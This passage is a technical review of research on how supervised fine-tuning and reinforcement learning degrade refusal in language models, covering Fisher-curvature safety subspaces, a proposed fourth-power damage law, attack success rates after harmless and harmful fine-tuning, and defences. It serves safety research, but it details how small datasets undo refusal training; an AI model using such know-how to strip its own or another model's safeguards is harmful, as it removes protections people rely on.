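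For a Fisher projection, the two-weight model shows how much rotation can matter. Suppose the change in the log-odds of refusal is now x − cy², where c is a constant. At the aligned weights, refusal still depends only on x. As y grows, the sensitive direction tilts, and c sets how fast and which way. The damage at short times, in units of ½p(1 − p)t⁴, is:

| Value of c | Unprotected training | Training with x held fixed |
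|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 1 |

All three cases meet the Alignment Instability Condition with the same γ. When c is 1, unprotected training drifts into the original safety subspace as the theorem predicts, but does no damage at this order because the set of equally safe weights curves in the same direction as the path. In this case, holding x fixed causes the kind of damage it is meant to prevent. The fourth-power law therefore needs a further condition on rotation.

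The appendix does account for rotation. It subtracts a term ρt² from the drift, where ρ grows with L and shrinks with the eigenvalue gap. It requires γ to be larger than ρ, but the inequality as derived requires γ to be more than twice ρ. In the main text, Springer and colleagues describe rotation as adding "only constant-factor and lower-order corrections", but ρt² has the same power of time as the drift, so whether it is minor depends on numbers they did not measure.

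Other findings are mixed on how much this geometry changes in practice. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuned* reports that fine-tuned models keep the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content, regardless of the fine-tuning method. That would favour a fixed estimate, although the leading eigenvectors could still change while the overall shape stays similar. But Guo and colleagues measured clear changes in safety curvature after harmless fine-tuning. One response is to update the subspace during training, as *SafeAnchor* (2026) does.

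Behaviour can also change without much movement along the direction a developer is monitoring. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed a refusal direction from models' weights and found that supervised fine-tuning could restore refusal while leaving the edit almost intact.

### From gradient flow to thousands of RL steps

The fourth-power law holds, at best, up to some short time t₀ that the proof does not specify. Extending it to a long run gives absurd numbers. If the divergence were 0.001 nats after 100 steps, the law would give 810 nats after 3,000 steps at the same learning rate. The parameters would have left the region where the expansion applies long before then.

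RLVR also departs from gradient flow because each update uses a limited sample of answers, which adds noise to the gradient. Suppose the average gradient is orthogonal to the safety subspace but the noise has a small component inside it. Independent noise builds up like a random walk, so the expected squared distance moved within the subspace grows in proportion to the number of steps, and so does the expected damage. Early in training, this damage could easily exceed a term that grows as t⁴.

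The expected reward is still a smooth function of the weights in an ordinary language model, so a similar expansion could describe an idealised version of RLVR. In GRPO, however, a question contributes no reward gradient when all 16 answers to it are right or all are wrong. The set of questions that drive learning therefore changes as the model improves, and a coupling measured on the first batch may be of little use for predicting the coupling on the thousandth. The theorem describes a way that long reasoning RL can damage safety, but it can't be used to predict whether a given run will do so.

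### Seven datasets and the overlap score

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of the theory with supervised fine-tuning. To test for low-rank sensitivity, they computed gradients on 100 safe responses from the BeaverTails safety dataset, reduced each module's gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and found that the eigenvalues fell steeply. Part of this fall was guaranteed, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. The steep fall among those 100 supports the claim that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, at least for this small sample of fixed responses.

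Directions in which safety is concentrated may also support other abilities. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that safety has a separate linear subspace that developers could isolate. The theorem can hold either way, but if the directions are shared, a new task's gradient is less likely to start out orthogonal to them, and blocking them is more likely to hinder learning.

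To test whether the Fisher matrix could identify dangerous training, Springer and colleagues defined an overlap score for the weight change ΔW in each module:

overlap score = vᵀFv,  with v = R vec(ΔW)

Here vec(ΔW) is ΔW flattened into one vector, and R is the random projection to 4,096 numbers. Apart from the projection and a missing factor of ½, this is the usual quadratic estimate of damage, with F held fixed at its value for the aligned weights. A developer can compute it only after fine-tuning, because ΔW is the result of that run. They could therefore use it to screen a trained model before safety testing, but would need a predicted ΔW to screen a dataset before training.

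They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, once with LoRA and once by training all the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then rated the responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The average scores were:

| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
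| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Random 100 (instructions) | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K Random 100 (school mathematics) | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 (selected instructions) | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad (harmful requests answered) | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

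Alpaca Top 100 contains ordinary instructions that earlier researchers selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples on an older LLaMA model. Springer and colleagues say that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but training LLaMA with LoRA on summaries or mathematics left its harmfulness essentially unchanged. The mathematics result for Qwen is more worrying for reasoning training, since only 100 school problems raised its harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42. But Qwen was trained to imitate written solutions, so this doesn't show that RLVR on the same problems would have the same effect.

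When all the weights were trained, the overlap score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. The financial and medical advice sets had profiles similar to Pure Bad, while summaries, random instructions and mathematics scored much lower. In these runs, a Fisher matrix computed before training was still informative about the finished model. This is only modest evidence for a fixed estimate, because six of the datasets had just 100 examples, or roughly 25 steps per pass at the listed batch size. The low overlap for mathematics also fits poorly with Qwen's harmfulness score of 3.42 after training on it, which is close to the scores after training on bad advice.

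The overlap score did not clearly distinguish Alpaca Top 100 from the harmless datasets, even though training all the weights on it raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise in the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca data may explain this. The noise could well be large enough, because projecting to 4,096 numbers estimates the cosine between two vectors with a typical error of about 0.016, which would make a weaker overlap hard to detect.

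Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new leading directions to the weight matrices, which makes the original Fisher matrix less reliable. If so, the estimate was out of date after about 75 steps, but they did not test this by recomputing the matrix. They also suggest that curvature coupling is stronger under LoRA and that the score does not capture it. But the score uses the final weight change, which already includes any drift caused by coupling, so coupling alone cannot explain the failure.

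None of these experiments measured damage over time, so none tested the fourth-power law. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues instead propose a quadratic law based on a fixed Fisher matrix. Across 30 tasks with LLaMA-3-8B, they report an R² of 0.991 between predicted and actual loss of alignment, where 1 is a perfect fit. The two laws can both be right. If each update has a steady component in the safety subspace, the distance grows with t and the damage with t². Springer and colleagues acknowledge this case and apply the fourth-power law only to training that starts out nearly orthogonal to the subspace.

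*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* gives more direct evidence that curvature matters, in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The model was fine-tuned on a narrow dataset and then trained again on pretraining data, and each step's effect on the fine-tuned behaviour was split into first- and second-order parts. The second-order part grew as the fine-tuning data became more concentrated, and could erase the behaviour even when the two gradients did not conflict. But the second-order part depends on the curvature of the old behaviour's loss, whereas the coupling in Springer and colleagues' proof comes from the curvature of the new task's loss. The experiment therefore supports the claim that sharp behaviours are fragile, but doesn't test whether the new task bends the training path towards them.

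### Drift towards a reversion direction

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), did follow the direction of drift step by step, but in activations rather than parameters. It proposes that long early training creates dominant patterns of behaviour, that later safety training moves the model only a short way from them, and that further fine-tuning tends to pull it back. The study uses the model's training history to define a reversion direction, v_rev, which points towards the earlier behaviour.

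In the main experiments, the cosine similarity between the model's drift and v_rev rose from 0.429 after the first update to 0.647 by step 20, so the angle between them fell from about 65 to 50 degrees. The similarity was 0.648 at step 100, so nearly all of the change happened within the first 20 steps.

The drift was already far from orthogonal to v_rev after one update, whereas the fourth-power law requires a nearly orthogonal start. The similarity rose because the drift turned towards v_rev, a reference direction that the researchers had defined from earlier training, so the rise does not show that a safety direction rotated.

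All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is easy to exceed, because it is only about 0.04 in a space with 4,096 coordinates, and real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Two unrelated changes could look similar just because both follow the directions in which activations vary most.

In a stronger test, blocking movement along v_rev changed the final similarity from 0.648 to −0.211 and reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss on the new task. A direction defined from past training thus remained useful for 100 steps of fine-tuning, which is evidence against the idea that every fixed direction quickly becomes useless. The study does not claim that v_rev is the only safety direction, and it limits its causal claim to the early reversion in its experiments.

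## Safety curvature measured before and after 100 training examples

Springer and colleagues' bound on rotation depends on how fast the Fisher matrix changes as the weights move, a rate they did not estimate. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues measured part of that change by computing safety Fisher matrices for a chat model, for the same model after extra safety training, and again after about 25 steps of harmless fine-tuning. The harmless fine-tuning raised the last layer's safety curvature elevenfold.

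### One Fisher matrix per block

Guo and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already refuse most harmful requests. They gave each model extra safety training on harmful requests paired with refusals, using 256 examples for one version (Align-256) and about 10,000 for another (Align-10k). Both versions had an attack success rate of 0% on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 100 to 5,000 ordinary instructions with answers. With five passes over the data and 20 examples per batch, training takes 25 steps for 100 examples and 1,250 steps for 5,000.

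Each block, meaning one weight matrix in one layer, had its own empirical Fisher matrix, computed from 100 harmful prompts with refusals as the fixed targets. A second set of matrices was computed from 100 science questions in the SciQ dataset, with the correct answers as targets. Computing the matrices block by block leaves out interactions between blocks.

Guo and colleagues define a block's sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of its matrix. If the empirical matrix approximates the true one well, this eigenvalue gives the curvature in the block's most sensitive direction.

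### Flatter after safety training, sharper after fine-tuning

In the starting model, safety curvature was more concentrated in a few directions than science curvature was. The largest eigenvalue made up 0.491 of the sum of the top 64 for safety, compared with 0.271 for science. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 0.718 and 0.223. Guo and colleagues do not give these shares for the aligned model, which a developer would use to estimate the protected directions.

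The wording of the targets may explain part of this gap. Refusals tend to resemble one another more than answers to science questions do, and similar targets produce similar gradients. If all 100 gradients had the same length and every pair had the same cosine similarity, a similarity of 0.37 would be enough to produce the safety share, and 0.18 would be enough to produce the science share. Guo and colleagues do not report a useful control, which would be to pair harmless prompts with one stock reply and measure how concentrated the resulting Fisher matrix is.

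Safety training lowered sharpness by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last ones. In the final layer's down-projection, the matrix that produces the feed-forward network's output, safety sharpness rose by a factor of 11.2. Science sharpness, measured for comparison in a model trained on science questions, rose by a factor of about 1.2.

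The same small dose of training caused a large loss of refusal. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI, in percent, after fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction set:

| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, starting model | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, Align-256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
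| Llama, Align-10k | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, starting model | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, Align-256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, Align-10k | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

When all the weights were trained, most of the damage came within the first 25 steps. With LoRA, the damage grew with the amount of data, so a short test would have made LoRA look much safer than it was after several hundred steps. A Llama model aligned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also took most of its damage early. Its attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 examples and was 67.9% after 5,000.

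The Llama models also lost general ability, although Guo and colleagues describe the damage as specific to safety. The Llama starting model's score on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, barely above guessing. Such harsh training doesn't represent what a careful developer would do. The Qwen starting model is better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile, because after 100 examples it lost only 4.6 points on MMLU while its attack success rate rose by 56 points.

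The researchers also tested whether the damage came from examples whose gradients conflict with safety. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful data, and trained on the 100 least similar. For Llama's Align-256, this selection lowered attack success to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded. The result is consistent with Springer and colleagues' point that training can cause harm even when its first step does not, although the gradients of the least similar examples may not be orthogonal to the safety subspace.

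Low sharpness after safety training also did not mean that the aligned model could tolerate large weight changes. After 100 examples, Llama's Align-10k did somewhat better than the starting model, but Qwen's did slightly worse.

### Why confident refusal makes the Fisher matrix small

The way the gradient is calculated may explain this. A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The derivative of the target's log-probability with respect to logit k is yₖ − pₖ, where pₖ is the model's probability for option k, and yₖ is 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. If the model gives the target a probability close to 1, all of these derivatives are close to zero.

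Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, follow this through to the importance of a classifier's final-layer weights:

Fₖ = E[ (pₖ − yₖ)² (∂zₖ/∂wₖ)² ]

zₖ is the logit and wₖ is a weight that feeds into it. The first factor depends only on how far the prediction is from the target, and the second describes how strongly the weight affects the logit. If the target's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the first factor falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 for the target's own weights, even if their effect on the logit stays the same.

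Guo and colleagues found a similar drop, about a hundredfold, after safety training. Their 100 prompts came from the set used to train Align-10k, so the model had already been trained to refuse those requests. Much of the measured drop in curvature could therefore reflect confidence on familiar examples. The size of the drop also depends on which Fisher matrix is used. In the one-weight refusal model used earlier, the same rise in confidence lowers the true Fisher only about ninefold, from 0.09 to 0.0099.

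Lower confidence alone can't explain how sharpness changed after harmless fine-tuning. A drop in the target probability from 0.99 to about 0.967 would be enough to raise the final layer's sharpness by a factor of 11.2. But the gradients in every layer depend on the same output error, so lower confidence should have raised sharpness in the middle layers too, and sharpness fell there. The fine-tuning must also have changed how the blocks affect the output, or how similar the gradients are across prompts.

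Protection methods that estimate importance on a confidently refusing model therefore probably underestimate it for the parameters where later training can do the most damage. This is an inference, because neither study tested a safety penalty. It matches the three-weight example for AlignGuard-LoRA, where the firmest refusal weakened the most.

Raising the penalty strength λ would not correct this error, because λ scales the penalty equally for every weight, while the error depends on the model's confidence, which varies between requests. Suppose a model refuses one kind of request with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.90, and the weights behind each have equal influence on the logits. The true Fisher gives the second kind about 90 times as much importance, and the empirical Fisher gives it 10,000 times as much. The leading eigenvectors of the empirical Fisher would then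 mostly describe the weaker refusals, and the penalty would barely constrain the weights behind the firmest ones.

Liu and Chang propose reversing the sign of every logit while computing the importances, so that confident correct predictions produce large gradients. The largest gain was for an image classifier that learned ten more tasks and ended with 58.9% accuracy, compared with 5.8% for ordinary EWC. After a vision-language model learned two more tasks, its accuracy on an earlier task was 66.5%, compared with 52.1% for EWC. Both versions learned the new tasks about equally well.

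These results suggest that vanishing importances are a practical problem, but the size of the gain may have other causes. Liu and Chang built their image experiments on PyCIL, a library that, according to van de Ven, squares the summed gradient of a whole batch. If they kept that code for ordinary EWC, the comparison could partly reflect a badly scaled penalty. Reversing the logits also breaks the link with KL divergence, so a developer could not use the new importances to predict how much a weight change would alter the model's answers.

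### Larger curvature is not the same as rotation

Guo and colleagues compare checkpoints by the ratio of their top eigenvalues. They define a safety subspace in an appendix, but they do not report cosine similarities or principal angles between the eigenvectors before and after fine-tuning. The 11.2-fold increase they report is therefore evidence that the size of the curvature changed, but it does not establish whether the sensitive directions rotated.

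If the curvature changed only in size and not in direction, a fixed projection would still block the right movement, but an EWC penalty would be about 11 times too weak along that direction. The missing comparison of eigenvectors before and after the 100 examples would need no further training, because the gradients used to compute the eigenvalues also give the eigenvectors. It would need a second batch of prompts at each checkpoint to measure how much the eigenvectors vary from sampling alone.

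*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports a seemingly opposite result. It compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after harmless fine-tuning by varying the weights along two directions and mapping the loss on a 20 × 20 grid. The curvature pattern differed by only 1.46% for harmful content, compared with 20.37% for ordinary instructions.

The two findings are compatible because the percentage is one minus the absolute correlation between the two curvature maps. A map and a copy of it with every value multiplied by 11.2 would have a correlation of 1. The study also appears to choose the two directions separately for each model from its own gradients, so the percentage could fail to detect a rotation of those directions. The percentage is evidence that the loss keeps its shape along two chosen directions, but it doesn't show that a frozen Fisher matrix remains accurate.

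### The refusal signal inside the model

Guo and colleagues also examined activations to find out whether fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to recognise a harmful request. They used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show which words would score highest if that layer were the last. They compared the highest score among refusal words with the highest among compliance words at the first position of the response.

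In Align-10k, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts output routing, the late computation that turns a recognised harmful request into a refusal, while leaving recognition largely intact. They don't show the same curves for harmless prompts, so some of the remaining refusal score may be unrelated to harm.

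Next, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation at one layer with the aligned model's activation on the same prompt, a technique called activation patching. At the final layer, this restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin between refusal and compliance. This is weak evidence that the damage is in the last layer, because only a normalisation and the output matrix come after it, so copying its activation copies almost everything that determines the next word.

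The smaller effects at earlier layers are more informative, because they mean that the fine-tuned model's later layers could still turn an aligned activation into compliance. These effects may still understate the earlier layers' role, because the researchers patched only one position and later layers could use the fine-tuned model's activations at every other position in the prompt.

The recovery experiments are better evidence that much of the safety training survived. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0%, and 50 safety examples did the same after 5,000 harmless examples. Starting the response with a phrase like "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in Align-10k and from 85.7% to 34.9% in Align-256. If repair is this easy after long training, a developer may have less need to protect particular directions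 during it. But Guo and colleagues do not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, and a model that refuses too much would also score 0%.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

A protection method works best if the directions that matter for safety matter little for anything else. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights and did not find them. They derived their candidate safety subspace from the weight change between a base model and its aligned version, or a version they had trained for safety, rather than from the Fisher matrix. The subspace consisted of the leading singular vectors of that change, which are the directions that account for most of it.

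In the first test, they fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update inside the candidate subspace. Harmful updates were no more concentrated there than mathematics updates. However, for both kinds of update, the part inside the subspace affected behaviour more than an equally large part inside a random subspace.

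The table shows how much of the full effect remained when a quarter of the directions were kept, calculated from the reported scores. The mathematics gain is the increase in accuracy on school mathematics problems, and the rise in harmfulness is measured on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Mathematics gain, leading directions | Mathematics gain, random subspace | Rise in harmfulness, leading directions | Rise in harmfulness, random subspace |
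|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the Qwen model, the leading directions roughly doubled both effects, as Ponkshe and colleagues argue. In Llama-2, they more than tripled the harmful effect but increased the mathematical one by only a third. The exact increases are uncertain because the accuracies are rounded to whole percentage points, but the same directions can matter more for one ability than for the other. A method might still gain more in safety than it loses in learning, at least in some models.

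In the second test, the researchers mixed harmful answers into the mathematics data, at 20% of the total. After training, they removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together as the researchers removed more directions. Removing the leading directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, with no clear extra benefit for safety. A projection defence is similar, but it removes the component at every training step.

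Ponkshe and colleagues then measured the overlap between the main directions of different updates, using the average squared cosine of the principal angles. The mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, harmful fine-tuning and alignment should have shared it, since they push refusal in opposite directions. The mathematical and harmful updates started from the same aligned weights and used the same training recipe, which may explain some of their overlap. That explanation works less well for the models that the researchers had trained for safety themselves, where the mathematical update overlapped most with the safety update.

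The last test compared activations on 5,000 prompts from each of three sets, one mathematical and two harmful. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics set. This does not rule out a refusal direction, because the comparison gives most weight to directions in which activations vary widely, and a direction with little variation could still strongly affect refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions can control refusal in a given checkpoint, but dispute that they form a stable subspace specific to safety.

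Safety curvature can be concentrated in a few directions and still overlap with the curvature of useful behaviour. Suppose a model has two weights, and both refusal and mathematics have a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The first direction holds 99% of the safety curvature, so it is easy to find and protect. But it also holds 99% of the mathematics curvature, so blocking updates along it would interfere with learning. Researchers could test how close real models come to this case by comparing the leading safety and science eigenvectors within each block. Guo and colleagues computed the safety and science matrices but do not report this comparison.

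Overlap also need not mean that protecting safety greatly reduces learning in practice. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, 2026) reports a subspace-based defence called GuardSpace. After training on school mathematics with GuardSpace, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 14.4% and 26.0% with an earlier defence. A better-designed defence can therefore improve both scores, though comparing two defences does not show how much either one reduces learning.

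Guo et al. and Ponkshe et al. studied supervised fine-tuning after alignment, not reinforcement learning. Training on Alpaca teaches a model to begin a direct answer to every instruction, which could make it more likely to comply from the first word and increase curvature, particularly in the last layers. RLVR on mathematics rewards some of the model's own solutions over others and may have little effect on that first word. It could still weaken refusal later in a chain of thought, and a Fisher matrix computed on short, fixed refusals might not reflect that change.

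## How long reinforcement learning runs change the weights

Nearly all measurements so far come from SFT. The most detailed study of weights after RLVR is *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It compared released checkpoints, including one trained for more than 3,000 steps, with their starting models, and found that RLVR hardly altered the main structure of the weight matrices, whereas SFT distorted it. The study did not use safety prompts, so its results do not show whether safety-critical directions stay the same.

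### The 3,000-step run and its moving reference

The longest run examined used ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a recipe from NVIDIA. The run started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe for the resulting model. The training data had about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with no category for refusing harmful requests.

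The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of the value in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. The engineers trained in eight consecutive stages. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the penalty's reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and cleared the optimiser's stored averages. They did this at least three times, once before the second stage and twice during the sixth and seventh.

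The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that with a fixed reference, the accumulated divergence dominates the objective after a few hundred steps and learning stalls. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for resets. In its worst-case example, the number of steps needed grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks for a basic policy-gradient method with a fixed reference, but only polynomially for a version of PPO with resets.

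Developers of long runs therefore have good reason to keep resetting the reference model. But the KL penalty then no longer keeps the model close to its starting point, as in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, so it cannot ensure that an old safety estimate stays valid.

### Counting the weights that changed

Zhu and colleagues counted how many weights had the same stored value before and after each stage of training:

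| Resulting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| DeepScaleR, from the model above | RLVR on mathematics | 53.8% |
| ProRL, from the same model | RLVR on mixed problems, over 3,000 steps | 38.4% |

The share of weights left unchanged ranged from 36% to 92% across all their RLVR checkpoints. The ProRL figure is near the bottom of that range, and *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that the share falls as training continues. Even so, the ProRL run left far more weights unchanged than the SFT stage before it.

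These percentages depend heavily on rounding. Most developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, so a weight has to change by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% before its stored value changes. The training software keeps a more precise copy, in which smaller changes can build up. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the sparsity mainly to the small learning rates used in RL, and Zhu and colleagues found that most of it disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

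The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the threshold used. Wu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by less than 0.00001, whatever its size, and got 77.36% for the same DeepScaleR checkpoint. A fixed threshold misses large relative changes in tiny weights. Zhu and colleagues scaled their threshold to the size of each weight, so their figure is better.

A whole run can change many weights even if each update changes few. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that each update changed fewer than 1% of stored weights throughout 800 steps. If each update changed a new random 1%, almost every weight would have changed by the end. Since many weights are unchanged even after longer runs, training must repeatedly change some of the same weights or reverse many of its changes.

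Safety-critical directions may still be unstable. The ProRL run changed the stored values of 61.6% of the weights, which is more than 900 million in a model of this size, and this count doesn't account for how strongly each weight affects refusal.

### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates": a limit on each step, the geometry of the starting model, and rounding.

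The first gate is a limit on how much one update changes the model's output distribution. If the KL divergence of a step Δ is at most K, then for small steps

√(ΔᵀFΔ) ≤ √(2K)

The left-hand side is the step's length in the Fisher norm, which gives more weight to movement in sensitive directions. This first bound is the quadratic KL estimate rearranged. Zhu and colleagues also bound the ordinary length of the step by √(2K/μ), where μ is the smallest curvature along the directions of the update. If some of those directions have almost no curvature, μ is close to zero and the second bound allows very large movements.

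They argue that the first gate operates even without a KL penalty, because common RL methods clip the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each token (a word or word fragment). But their general bound grows with the length of the answer. With a clipping range of 0.2 and an answer of 8,000 tokens, it allows about 1,800 nats of divergence, which is too loose to be a real restriction. They derive a tighter bound for small steps. In their run without a KL penalty, divergence from the starting model rose steadily, so limiting each step did not prevent drift over the run.

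The second gate concerns where the limited step goes. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a singular value that gives its strength. The input and output directions are called singular vectors, and the principal subspaces are the spans of the strongest k of them on each side. A theorem by Wedin limits how far an update ΔW can rotate these subspaces:

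sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

Here θ is the largest principal angle, ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of the update, and the denominator is the gap between the last singular value kept and the first one dropped. This bound applies to a different matrix from Springer and colleagues' bound on the safety subspace, but both are useless when the gap is small compared with the change.

Zhu and colleagues combine Wedin's theorem with the KL limit to bound the rotation in one step. Over thousands of steps, the sum of these bounds can become too large to be useful, so evidence for stability over a long run has to come from measurements.

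The third gate is rounding, which makes the pattern of updates look sparser than it is.

### Small rotations and a stable pattern of updates

To test the second gate, Zhu and colleagues used principal angles to measure how far the principal subspaces rotated during training in three settings: the ProRL run, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with SFT and then RLVR, and a pair of 14-billion-parameter models, one trained with each method. The subspaces rotated only slightly under RLVR and much more under SFT. RLVR barely changed the singular values. The 14-billion-parameter comparison is the fairest because both methods started from the same model and reached similar mathematical performance.

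Measuring curvature directly on long chains of thought was impractical, so the study used "principal weights" as a proxy. These are the largest entries in a matrix after it is reduced to its strongest components, and earlier work had found that disturbing them severely damages reasoning. RLVR changed principal weights less often than chance would predict and small weights more often. Rounding could explain part of this, since a large weight needs a larger absolute change before its stored value changes. This objection applies less to the measured rotations.

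Training only some of the weights gave more direct evidence. After 500 steps of RLVR, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was:

| Weights trained | Share of linear-layer weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 58.59% |
| Principal only | 50% | 55.44% |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 56.90% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 58.37% |
| Random selection | 74% | 56.89% |

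A developer could therefore freeze about a quarter of these weights, chosen once from the starting model, and lose almost no mathematical accuracy. If the frozen weights were also the ones that refusal depends on, freezing them would protect refusal with little loss of accuracy, but Zhu and colleagues did not test refusal.

The pattern of changes was also fairly consistent over time. In their own run, the researchers compared how densely each row and column of an attention matrix had changed after 240, 720 and 1,200 gradient updates. The density grew, but its peaks and troughs stayed in the same places. At four updates per training step, these checkpoints correspond to steps 60, 180 and 300, so they cover only about a tenth as many steps as the ProRL run.

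Five separate RLVR runs from the same starting model changed many of the same weights. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either run in a pair were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

Zhu and colleagues scrambled two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model by rotating and reordering parts of their weight matrices in ways that left the model's output unchanged. After RLVR, the updates' overlap with those from an unscrambled run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others. They call this strong causal evidence that the starting model's geometry steers the updates. But scrambling also moves the weights to new positions, so even an equivalent change to the model would have appeared in different places and reduced the position-by-position overlap. The test shows that the pattern of updates depends on how the weights are arranged, but it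 doesn't establish that curvature is the cause.

The same small rotations appeared in six agents trained with RL for tasks such as web research, software engineering and online shopping. These results are more relevant to the safety question because the agents started from instruction-tuned chat models. Two models trained on human preferences also showed small rotations. One of them was trained with SimPO, which uses fixed pairs of answers and no reference model, so sampling answers from the current model may not be necessary for small rotations.

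### What the 2026 studies corrected

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, changes how to interpret the stable singular values. At the same ProRL endpoint, only about 3% of the total weight change, measured by length, was needed to account for the change in singular values.

Small changes to singular values during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) do not by themselves show that training avoids changing them, because a random update would have much the same effect. A square matrix with 1,500 rows has 2.25 million entries but only 1,500 singular values, so on average 1/1,500 of a small random update's squared length, or about 2.6% of its length, lies in the directions that alter them. *ISO* corrects for matrix size with a score that equals 1 for a random update. Average scores ranged from 1.02 to 1.35 for RLVR and from 89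 to 1,364 for the preceding supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage. RLVR therefore showed no special tendency to preserve singular values, whereas SFT updates were heavily concentrated in the directions that change them.

In *ISO*, the change in singular values was about 0.01% of the size of the starting weights and 3% of the total change, so the total change was roughly 0.3% of the size of the starting weights. This is small for more than 3,000 steps, which makes a local approximation more plausible than the step count alone would suggest. But the change improved reasoning considerably, so it could also be enough to change refusal.

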